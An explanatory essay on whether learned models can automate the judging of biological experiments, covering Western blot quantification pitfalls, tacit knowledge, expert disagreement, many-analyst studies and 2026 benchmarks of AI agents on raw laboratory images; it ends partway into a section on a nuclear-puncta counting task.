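# How far machine learning can automate the judging of experimental results in biology

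## What judging a biological experiment involves

Judging a biological experiment means deciding what an instrument has measured, whether to trust the measurement, what it shows and what to do next. Biologists base these decisions on the readout, which is the image, number or table that the experiment produces. They usually learn to judge readouts over years of laboratory work alongside experienced colleagues. Researchers are now trying to automate some of this judging with computer models that learn from large collections of images and text.

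The work splits into four tasks:

1. **Reading the measurement.** Someone has to turn the readout into a statement of what is there, such as the number of cells in an image.
2. **Checking that it is valid.** The number may reflect the sample, or it may reflect a technical error, meaning a pattern in the data that comes from handling or equipment and not from biology.
3. **Drawing a conclusion.** This means saying what the measurement implies for the question behind the experiment, and how strongly.
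4. **Choosing the next step.** The options include repeating the experiment, changing it, running a different one and stopping.

The order is loose. A strange conclusion sends people back to check the measurement, and a check often turns into the next experiment.

Developers of tests for AI have arrived at similar lists. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), which announces a set of test problems in computational biology, lists three decisions: whether a pattern is biology or noise, whether the data are good enough to answer the question, and how the result should change the plan. The accompanying paper, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), presents the work as a path from raw data through quality checks, a statistical model and its diagnostics to a go or no-go decision. Both give little space to reading the measurement, probably because computational biologists tend to start from numbers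 that an instrument has already produced. The list in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) is closer to laboratory work and includes reconciling conflicting results and troubleshooting assays (standard procedures for measuring something).

### One experiment through all four tasks

A Western blot is a common assay for detecting a particular protein and estimating how much of it a sample contains. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug lowers a certain protein in cultured cells. The researcher breaks open treated and untreated cells and heats their proteins with a detergent, which unfolds them and coats them with negative charge. An electric field then pulls the proteins through a gel, each sample in its own lane, and small proteins travel further than large ones. A second field moves them from the gel onto a membrane. *Brief guide to western blot assays* (Ha, Park and colleagues,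 2025) describes the next steps. One antibody binds the target protein, and a second antibody, which carries an enzyme, binds the first. The enzyme makes a chemical give off light, and a film or camera records a band wherever the protein sits.

Reading the measurement means finding the right band in each lane and measuring its intensity, usually with image software. Here the target band's intensity is 1,200 units in the untreated lane and 600 in the treated lane, so the drug appears to have halved the amount of protein.

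The drop could also come from putting less sample in the second lane. To check, researchers measure a loading control in the same lanes, which is another protein that cells supposedly make at a constant level, such as actin or tubulin. In this experiment the loading control falls too, from 1,000 units to 500. Dividing the target by the loading control gives 1,200/1,000 = 1.2 for the untreated cells and 600/500 = 1.2 for the treated ones. The target protein has not changed relative to the amount of sample, and the apparent halving comes from loading half as much.

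An expert would still have questions, because that division rests on assumptions the four numbers cannot confirm.

Measuring protein from a western blot assumes that the signal rises in proportion to the amount of protein. But a film or camera can only register so much light, and once a band is saturated, more protein no longer raises the reading. Bell (2016), in *Quantifying western blots*, shows a series of bands with increasing amounts of protein in which all those from 64 nanograms upwards give the same reading. He also describes a group comparing normal mouse cells with mutant ones. The tubulin bands matched, which suggested equal loading, so the protein of interest seemed to have dropped in the mutant. In fact the group had accidentally loaded more of the normal sample, and the saturated film hid the extra tubulin. With equal loading, the protein of interest showed no difference between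 the normal and mutant cells.

The same trap fits the numbers above. Researchers often expose the membrane separately for each protein, so the loading control has its own ceiling.

| Situation | Untreated ratio | Treated ratio | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bands below saturation | 1,200/1,000 = 1.2 | 600/500 = 1.2 | none |
| Loading control cannot read above 500 | 1,200/500 = 2.4 | 600/500 = 1.2 | a false halving |
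| Untreated loading control reads 1,000 but should read 1,500 | 1,200/1,000 = 1.2 | 600/500 = 1.2 | none, though the true ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, a rise of half |

The first and last rows have the same readout but require different conclusions, and more careful arithmetic can't resolve the difference. Taylor, Berkelman and colleagues (2013), in *A Defined Methodology for Reliable Quantification of Western Blot Data*, argue that the only way to find the usable range is to dilute a pooled sample two-fold several times and see where the signal stops tracking the amount of protein, for every antibody in the study. Butler, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Westerns*, confirmed the problem in proteins from uterine muscle and suspect that much of the published Western blot data is badly compromised. That is a broad claim to draw from one tissue, though they also rely on earlier papers that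 reported the same difficulties.

The loading control may also be a poor choice. Bell points out that the level of such proteins can vary between tissues and experimental conditions. If the drug halved tubulin as well as the target, the four numbers in the example would appear even with equal loading, and dividing by tubulin would hide a real effect. Staining all the protein in each lane and using the total as the reference would help distinguish this case from unequal loading.

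The antibody may bind something other than the target. A band's position on a Western blot helps identify the protein because it shows roughly how large the protein is. If several bands appear, Ha and colleagues recommend using a short piece of RNA to suppress production of the target. The band that then fades is the target's.

The expert would also ask whether anyone had repeated the experiment, and how. Running the same cell extract on a second gel tests how the gel was handled, while growing and treating fresh cells tests whether the effect comes back. Repeating an experiment averages out chance variation but does little against a mistake that recurs each time. The figure in Bell's example is misleading even though it reports three independent experiments and a statistically significant difference.

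This blot does not support the idea that the drug lowers the protein, but it does not show that the drug has no effect either, since saturation or a shifting loading control could be masking one. Tan and Li (2025) build a teaching exercise on this kind of ambiguity in *Reflection and Experimental Rigor Are Our AiMS*, a guide to experimental design. Trainees list the outcomes an experiment might have and write at least one biological and one technical explanation for each. In their example, a student injects a virus carrying a fluorescent marker into a mouse brain to see where certain neurons send their fibres. If a region stays dark, the neurons may not reach it, or the virus may have infected too few of them. If the region lights up, the fibres may go there, or the virus may have spread to neighbouring cells.

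Researchers use controls to separate such explanations. A control is a sample with a result known in advance, included to show whether the experiment worked. *The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) distinguishes negative controls, which should show no effect, from positive controls, which should show a known one. For the blot, cells that lack the target protein would be a negative control for the antibody, and cells treated with a drug already known to lower the protein would be a positive control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives a more general version of the idea. Among the grounds for believing an apparatus's results, it lists checking that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena and finding agreement between instruments that have different sources of error.

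A failed control usually means the experiment was flawed, but Schneider collects cases where it led to a discovery. Around 1980, Thomas Cech's group was studying splicing, the step in which a cell cuts a stretch out of an RNA molecule. The RNA spliced even in the negative control, which lacked the cell extract that was supposed to drive the reaction. The group first suspected that a protein was stuck to the RNA, but when they made the RNA without cells, it still spliced. The RNA was splicing itself, a finding that earned Cech a share of a Nobel Prize. A rule that discards every experiment with a failed control would usually be right, but it would have rejected this one.

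The researcher then has to choose the next step. For the blot, they could reload equal amounts, run a dilution series, stain for total protein, suppress the target to test the antibody, or treat new cells. Reloading is quick and deals with the most obvious fault. A dilution series takes longer but would make every later blot in the project easier to trust. If the drug is one of fifty candidates, it may be sensible to drop it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, treat choosing the test that can most quickly support or refute a hypothesis as a separate skill. This skill is also hard to practise on tidy examples. *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students* (2024) separates exercises in which the correct outcome is known and the data look wrong from exercises in which nobody knows the correct outcome. Most troubleshooting in research laboratories is of the second kind.

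### Two kinds of learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. The kind that biologists have used for longer is built for a single assay. It takes one type of readout in a fixed format and returns one type of answer, such as an outline around each cell nucleus or a score for image quality. During training, software compares the model's answer for each example with a label, the answer it should have given, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference.

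The labels often come from people who have outlined or classified thousands of images by hand, but they can also come from a second measurement. For example, *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that predict from an ordinary light-microscope image what a fluorescent image would show. Labels for that task can be fluorescent images of the same cells, which don't depend on human judgment.

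A single-assay model for Western blots might learn from images in which experts had marked each band as usable or saturated, then estimate the probability that a new band is usable. This would cover reading the measurement and part of checking it. The model would have no information about the drug or about which sample ran short that morning. It would output only probabilities, so it could not suggest a test of the antibody.

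The other kind starts from a general language model. It learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, so the text itself serves as the labels. Developers then train it further with human ratings and with problems whose answers a computer can check. None of this requires labelled blots. Much of what the model learns about blots comes from the papers, manuals and discussions in its training data. An agent is a language model that can run code and use tools over many steps.

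An agent takes in a written request and a set of files, and it can return tables, images, a written conclusion or a recommendation. Pan and colleagues give the agent raw microscope images, an instruction, an output folder and at most four hours. The images are often too large to feed to the language model directly, so the agent has to examine them by writing code and producing smaller views. It may also use single-assay models such as Cellpose, which outlines cells, so the two kinds of model are not strictly alternatives.

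An agent can in principle attempt all four tasks, but how much of the judging it does depends largely on how much the person writing the request has already done. For each problem, Pan and colleagues prepared a brief instruction in the voice of a biologist who wants a measurement, and a detailed one in which an image-analysis expert recommends a procedure and suggests settings. An agent that succeeds only with the detailed instruction has carried out an analysis that someone else chose.

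### How one would know

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They score each response against a reference answer, called the ground truth. For biological experiments, that answer is usually open to dispute.

Pan and colleagues take theirs from published studies, which ties each task to a question that biologists have asked. But a published result can be wrong. A benchmark that used the mistaken figure in Bell's example would have penalized a model for noticing the saturated tubulin. Published figures are also selected. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built on figures from papers may miss.

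OpenAI argues that real historical data often allow several defensible analyses, and a score may then reward agreement with whoever wrote the question. To avoid this, the company generated the data for GeneBench-Pro by computer, so that the true causes were known exactly. However, simulated data contain only the faults their designers thought to include.

Reilly and colleagues use a laboratory's records to score an agent against what the laboratory decided at the time. For choosing the next step, this is about as close to real work as a test can get without running the experiments. But it measures agreement with one group of people, who may have overlooked a better option.

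A laboratory that has to act on single results also needs to know which of a model's judgments it can trust. If it knows only that the model is right about 80 blots in 100, it can't tell which 80. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the blots it calls valid with 90% confidence are valid. With such a model, a laboratory could accept the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a person.

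The question is which of the four tasks learned models can take over, under what conditions, and what evidence would show that they had. Two proposed limits affect when models can take over a task. Experts may rely on tacit knowledge, which they have never put into words, so it may be missing from the text that language models learn from. A model may also lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from its training data, for instance because they come from another laboratory. The evidence also has a weakness, because labels and ground truth often come from the opinions of experts, who do not always agree.

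## What trained experts know and how far they agree

The term tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the claim that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. Polanyi thought universities teach a good deal of such knowledge in their laboratories and hospitals. Students learn to identify specimens by practising under a teacher, and a taxonomist may need many years to become expert at classifying new insects.

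Polanyi thought that even good textbooks could not convey everything an expert knows. When people recognise a face, they rely on its features without attending to them, and a feature looks different once they single it out. He also noted that a teacher cannot keep defining terms with more words and eventually has to point at an example. The pupil then has to work out alone what would make another specimen count as the same thing, because the teacher is unable to say it.

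If Polanyi is right, a biologist who distrusts a blot at a glance may be using knowledge that appears in no manual.

### Copying a laser from written instructions

The best-known evidence comes from physics. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a new gas laser whose design a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The laser suited his purpose because each copy would either work or fail.

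Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned someone with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked with one. Even then, first attempts often failed, and people went back for more visits and calls. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it couldn't find out why the copy didn't work.

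Collins later explained one cause in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire had to be long, and its inductance (opposition to changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne (2026) note in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that copying the frame could work without anyone understanding inductance.

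Some requirements in the instructions also turned out not to matter. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Two others built lasers that worked, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other, in America, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

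This is good evidence that the written record was inadequate, but weaker evidence that the knowledge could not have been written down, because some of the scientists were withholding information. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A later article did give scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors.

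In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge that he had earlier run together:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science could in principle describe it, even though the cyclist can't.
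- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living in the group. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

He expects to find all three in most skilled work. A machine can take over much of a master baker's labour, but deciding how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable draws on collective knowledge.

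### A routine procedure in biology

Biology has a case similar to the laser's, but it involves a much more routine procedure, the plasmid prep. This is the standard way of extracting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. By the early 1990s there were manuals and commercial kits for the prep, and senior scientists handed it to juniors as a chore. Jordan and Lynch (1992) spent time in laboratories that used the prep and interviewed the people doing it for *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*.

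Jordan and Lynch found that each laboratory did the prep in its own way, and some had different criteria for an acceptable yield. Methods also varied within laboratories. A new researcher, whom they call Edward, asked his nine colleagues to show him their methods and got nine different procedures, none of which matched the written one. Nobody could give him a sensible reason for the differences. Edward followed the written procedure, which kept failing until at some point it began to work. He told Jordan and Lynch that he wasn't doing anything differently, and attributed the change to having made all the mistakes.

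In another case, the head of a laboratory ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly, and results became acceptable. One technician then turned out to have been leaving out two steps without realising it. His results were "superb", and he was saving an hour on a three-hour procedure. The rest of the laboratory adopted his version and went on teaching it after he left.

Molecular biologists know that protocols don't describe exactly what people do. Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, describes this as widely understood and discusses criminal trials in which defence lawyers used the difference to attack forensic technicians.

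Not every unwritten habit is knowledge, though. One of the laboratories turned off the overhead lights whenever someone was handling DNA. Others insisted on particular flasks, or sterilised equipment that was already sterile. The scientists called some of these practices superstitions. A model might do just as well without learning them, and the steps the technician left out suggest that some of the written procedure was unnecessary too.

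### The argument against automation, and the replies

These studies are the basis of an argument that tacit knowledge limits how far machines can judge experiments. It goes like this:

1. Experts judge experiments partly with knowledge that nobody has put into words.
2. A model can learn only from what people or instruments have recorded.
3. Knowledge that nobody has put into words is missing from those records.
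4. So a model lacks part of what experts use, and will judge worse wherever that part matters.

The third step is the doubtful one, because a model can learn from an expert's labels without anyone stating a rule. Suppose an expert labels each of ten thousand images as usable or spoiled. She has written no rules, and perhaps she couldn't, but her labels record what her knowledge leads her to decide.

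The argument applied more strongly to older programs. In the 1980s and 1990s, developers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code, so the programs lacked anything the specialists couldn't put into words. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that neural networks, which learn from examples, come much closer to how people pick up a group's practices.

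Polanyi's own evidence supports the reply. He describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they got it wrong. The shock served as a label, so the subjects had learned from labelled examples to make a distinction they couldn't describe. Nothing in the set-up requires the learner to be human. Edward's months of failed preps look similar, with the yield of each attempt as the label.

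Some philosophers attribute tacit knowledge to the models themselves. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term, which concerns the internal causes of a system's behaviour. Collins would not accept this, because he thinks only beings that share our social life can know anything. For a laboratory, this dispute matters less than whether the model's answers are right.

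Defenders of the original argument have two good replies. The first is that someone has to supply the labels. If experts do it, the model copies their judgement and covers only the distinctions they marked. A second measurement can sometimes replace the expert, as with the fluorescent images described earlier, but no instrument can label a result as convincing enough to publish.

The second concerns what never enters the records. Laboratories seldom write up failed runs. A technician may notice that a culture smells wrong, or that someone left the plates out over lunch, but neither fact reaches the data file. Even published work leaves out a lot. Ezer and Whitaker (2019), in *Data science for the scientific life cycle*, give the example of a team that disables a gene and finds that the plants grow shorter. The team's paper will probably state that losing the gene makes plants short, without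 mentioning that this held under one set of lighting and temperature conditions.

More examples do not help if they all lack the relevant fact. A model trained on a thousand circuit diagrams for the TEA laser, each marked "worked" or "failed", still could not learn that the wire must be short, because the diagrams do not show its length. A model trained on photographs of the benches might have found the pattern before the physicists did.

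How much of experts' tacit knowledge a model can learn from examples depends on which of Collins's three kinds is involved. Examples work best for somatic, or bodily, knowledge, at least when the task is judging results. Running an experiment takes steady hands, but the bodily skill needed to judge the readout is mostly trained perception, and labelled images can convey much of that.

A model can learn relational knowledge from data when the unspoken fact leaves a trace there. When it doesn't, researchers can record more, for instance by filming the bench or logging the time of each step. This may be tedious and expensive, but it is possible in principle. Much relational knowledge has also reached print since the 1970s, and language models have outscored trained virologists on a troubleshooting test meant to probe this sort of practical knowledge. Writing more down does not always help, however.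 Agents given an expert's detailed procedure for analysing microscope images scored no higher than they did without it.

Collective knowledge is the one kind that the reply does not account for. For example, how pure a plasmid has to be depends on how the laboratory will use it and what its peers will accept. Labels can record such a standard as it was when the labellers applied it, but a model trained on them will keep applying it after the field's standard has changed.

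Collins and Thorne add that experts must also decide which papers to take seriously. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor that attacked their detectors. The physicists chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal and recognised a familiar type of crank argument. Experts learn what to ignore largely through conversation in small groups, which language models don't take part in. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from the written literature, but they doubt physicists would be comfortable relying on it, because a measure based on what is already prominent would also screen out new ideas.

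I expect this would leave people to set and revise the standards, which is a smaller role than judging each experiment. Collins and Thorne are fairly optimistic about parts of biology. They call molecular biology a "hypernormal science", meaning that by the end of a PhD researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that they make progress by solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute. This is hard to reconcile with the disagreement among Edward's nine colleagues. Perhaps molecular biologists agree on what a good result looks like and differ only on how to get one. If so, they agree on what matters for automating judgement. But that agreement can't be assumed, and researchers have measured it in several fields.

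### Agreement on what is in an image

Pathologists count dividing cells in tumour samples because tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous. A dividing cell has visibly condensed chromosomes, but some dying cells look similar at a glance, and a poor stain can make an ordinary nucleus look much the same.

For *Mitotic Figure Recognition* (2012), Malon, Brachtel and colleagues had three pathologists classify more than 4,200 candidate cells from breast tissue as dividing or not. The pathologists' agreement ranged from slight to moderate, and some were consistently more likely than others to call a cell dividing.

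"Slight" and "moderate" are conventional names for ranges of Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose pathologists A and B each classify the same 100 cells:

| | B: dividing | B: not dividing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dividing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not dividing | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 cells, which sounds respectable. But both of them call most cells non-dividing, so they would often agree even if they were guessing. If A said "dividing" at random 20% of the time and B 15% of the time, they would both say it for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cells, and both say "not dividing" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. That makes 71% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

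κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.48 is usually classed as moderate, and anything up to 0.20 as slight. If each pathologist had called half the cells dividing, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. The raw percentage understates how hard it is to agree on rare events. Of the 25 cells in the table that at least one pathologist called dividing, the two agreed on only 10.

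The totals of 20 and 15 are fairly close, which hides much of this disagreement. *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer* (Veta and colleagues, 2016) found the same in practice, with pathologists often disagreeing about individual cells even when their counts were similar. A benchmark that scores only the final count would also miss this disagreement.

### Agreement on what the data show

Counting cells is part of reading the measurement. To see how far experts agree on conclusions, researchers have run "many-analyst" studies, in which separate teams get the same data and question.

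Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans taken while 108 people made decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the gamble. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one question, 84% of teams answered yes, and on three others about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did.

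Given those shares, two teams picked at random would give the same answer about 70% of the time. Chance alone would produce 60% agreement, because most answers were "no". The version of kappa for many judges is about 0.26, lower than for the two imaginary pathologists.

In a similar but larger study in ecology, *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) offered two unpublished datasets to 174 teams with 246 analysts. One question was whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. On average, the 141 usable estimates showed less growth, but they ranged from a large reduction to almost none, and a few showed significantly more growth. The other question was how grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings. Most of the 85 usable estimates lay between weakly negative and weakly positive, with a few extreme outliers.

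Some of this disagreement comes from the way researchers count it. In an earlier social science study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. But *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reported that 90% of the standardised estimates fell between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the teams had found effects close to zero, but sorting the estimates by statistical significance made them look further apart than they were.

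The same objection applies in part to the brain-imaging study. Many teams that gave different answers had produced very similar maps of brain activity earlier in their analyses, and when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found a clear consensus about which regions were active. The objection is weaker for the blue tit study, where the estimates themselves were far apart.

The evidence is mixed on whether better experts agree more. Gould and colleagues had other researchers review the analyses, and the ratings were not strongly related to how far a team's result lay from the average, so a reviewer reading the methods could not have picked out the unusual results. But in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), 38 teams analysed data from an optical method of brain imaging, and those that were more confident in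 their analysis agreed more. These teams also tended to be more experienced. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a many-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a similar pattern in an earlier project on football referees, where analysts whose peers had more confidence in them reached more similar results. It also cites a re-analysis that attributed much of the spread in that project's results to the teams having interpreted the question in four different ways.

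Two teams that interpret an unclear question differently may both answer correctly, so their disagreement need not mean that either analysed the data poorly. An automated judge that returns one confident answer hides this ambiguity. An agent could instead run dozens of defensible analyses and report how much the results vary, which few laboratories have the staff to do by hand.

### What disagreement does to a model's score

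When a model is tested against experts' labels, the experts' mistakes count against the model. Suppose two experts are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently and agree on 85 cells in 100. Each must be right about 92% of the time, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 is about 0.85. A model that was right about every cell would then score 92% against either expert's labels, only seven points more than the 85% scored by a model that was as accurate as the experts.

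Labelling by majority vote raises the limit on accuracy. The majority of three such experts would be right about 98% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But people who trained in the same laboratory have probably learned some of the same mistakes.

A model can also score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other because it has learned one expert's mistakes. If an expert always mistakes a certain kind of dying cell for a dividing one, a model trained on her labels can learn to do the same. It might then score 97% when tested against her labels while being no more accurate than she is. It therefore helps to have different people label the training and test images.

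Disagreement among experts also makes them a weaker standard for judging a model. A model that agrees with each of two pathologists as well as they agree with each other could stand in for a third. That may help a busy hospital, but it doesn't show that any of the three is counting dividing cells correctly. Where possible, it is better to check judgments against something other than opinion. For doubtful cells, pathologists can use a stain for a form of histone protein that builds up during division. A dilution series provides a similar check for a western blot. Conclusions are harder to check this way because often the only test is another experiment.

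### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists compared experts with simple statistical rules long before anyone trained a neural network on cells. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which a clinician and a formula tried to predict the same thing, such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula nearly always did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

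One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while a person weighs the evidence differently from case to case. This advantage should carry over to laboratory work with many similar cases and recorded outcomes, such as deciding which of ten thousand images from one microscope are in focus.

It applies less well to the rest of judging. The formulas in these studies used information that was already in a usable form, often because a person had scored an interview or recorded a symptom. The outcomes were also defined in advance, and there were past cases from which to build the formula. A biologist interpreting a new kind of experiment may have no past cases.

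Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he usually does, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. The self-splicing RNA in Cech's negative control was a fact of this type. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, which makes their predictions less accurate overall than the formula's. A laboratory that lets its staff overrule a model would benefit from recording how often they were right to do so.

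## Tests on raw laboratory images and instrument readings

Meehl's formulas used information that a person had already put into a usable form. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead give a model raw data, which may be a photograph of a gel, a stack of microscope images or the output of an instrument. These benchmarks mostly test the first two tasks, reading the measurement and checking that it is valid.

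### Everyday readouts

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has 100 tasks from routine laboratory work. OpenAI built them from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article about the release. The model receives gel images, microscope images, instrument readings or photographs of colony plates (dishes where bacteria have grown into visible spots). It must read the data, find mistakes and decide whether the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. A model's score is the average share of the available points that it earns.

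GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, both at a setting that lets the model reason for longer. A gain of 23 percentage points is too large to be chance, even with only 100 tasks. OpenAI was testing its own models, but that matters little here because it made both. It would be a bigger concern in a comparison with a competitor's model.

Astra still lost a third of the points. One of the tasks it failed involved colony PCR, in which a researcher copies a stretch of DNA from several colonies and runs the copies on a gel to find the colony that carries the intended DNA. Astra correctly identified two patterns of bands but misapplied knowledge about the experiment, so it matched the patterns to the wrong identities and picked the wrong colony.

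In the other task, Astra counted colonies on a plate and got a total about 12% above the reference. It missed some real colonies and marked some empty places as colonies, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. On a plate of 100 colonies, for example, missing 8 and marking 20 empty places would give 112. The total therefore understates the error, just as the pathologists' similar counts did when they disagreed about individual cells.

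OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not make the model's laboratory judgments reliable. It lists interpreting images, checking controls and using experimental context as areas that need work.

### Published image analyses, done again

The tasks in BIABench are longer. Pan and colleagues took 16 published studies, kept the raw images and the biological question, and had agents produce the measurement behind each study's conclusion. The images show anything from bacteria to human cells, and the tasks range from outlining nuclei in a tissue slice to following dividing bacteria through 800 frames of video.

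Each agent's language model works through a harness, the program that gives it files and runs its code. Pan and colleagues first compared six harnesses, three general coding tools and three built for biology, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran each agent three times on every task. They then kept two of the harnesses and changed the model.

A scoring program compares the agent's files with the published result and returns an outcome score from 0 to 1. The measure depends on the task. For outlines it is usually the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the agent and the reference each mark 100 pixels as nucleus and 80 of those pixels are the same, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.80. On the tissue task, this measure does not depend on where one nucleus ends and the next begins, so an agent that merged two touching nuclei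 would score almost as well, although its count would be wrong.

The best mean score was 0.65. Two combinations reached it: Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol, and DeepSeek Harness with Claude Opus 5. Since the tasks use such different measures, this does not mean that 65% of the results were right. The scores of the second combination on nine of the tasks give a better idea:

| Task | Images | Mean outcome score |
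|---|---|---|
| Measuring a protein's move into the nucleus at rising doses | flat | 0.98 |
| Outlining nuclei in stained tissue | flat | 0.88 |
| Counting neural cells | flat | 0.75 |
| Tracking bacteria | flat, over time | 0.97 |
| Outlining cells in zebrafish embryos | 3D | 0.84 |
| Outlining blood vessels in mouse brain | 3D | 0.53 |
| Timing when two proteins first overlap in dividing cells | flat, over time | 0.26 |
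| Measuring how nuclear pores reassemble after division | 3D, over time | 0.25 |
| Counting bright spots in each nucleus | 3D | 0.10 |

Routine work on flat images mostly went well. No agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 0.19 on the nuclear pores or 0.05 on the bright spots, and no agent using another model scored above 0.25 or 0.10. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the added third dimension or time axis. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents did very well on the bacteria and the zebrafish cells. Those two tasks mainly require finding objects and, for the bacteria, linking them between frames. The tasks with the lowest scores require several steps that depend on each other. To measure nuclear pores, an agent has to find the moment of division, outline two new nuclei in every frame and then measure a protein in different parts of each nucleus's surface.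 A mistake at any step spoils the later ones. With only 16 tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of more steps from that of more complicated images.

The small number of tasks also limits comparisons between agents. Scores varied so much from task to task that the mean of 0.65 has a margin of about 0.14 either way, and a different set of 16 studies could easily have changed the order of the leading agents. The harnesses built for biology had no overall advantage. General coding tools scored best or tied for best on 14 of the 16 tasks. Pan and colleagues helped develop one of the biology agents, Agentic-J, but it came fifth of six, so there is little sign that they favoured it.

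Some high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The task at the top of the table has no reference answer. Its scoring program instead checks that the protein's movement into the nucleus increases with the dose, that repeated samples agree, and that treated cells differ from untreated ones. An answer could pass all these checks even if every value were wrong by the same factor.

In another task, the agent compares successive stages of SARS-CoV-2 infection in cells. The published study found a significant difference in two of the three comparisons. If each comparison counts equally, an agent that called all three significant and put the stages in the expected order would score 0.77. In the tests with other models, five of the seven combinations scored exactly 0.77, which could result from either careful measurement or guessing.

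All 16 datasets are public, so the models may also have learned about the studies during training. Pan and colleagues forbade the agents to look up the source papers, and they audited the logs and found that agents had gone online only for software and its documentation. This rules out copying during the test, but the agents could still have remembered the studies from training, although memory evidently did not help them much with the bright spots.

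### One task from images to score

The bright spots come from a study of a brain tumour whose cells make an abnormal protein that gathers into small clumps, called puncta, in the nucleus. Researchers put the tumour's version of the protein and two mutated versions into cultured human cells to see whether the mutations changed the clumping.

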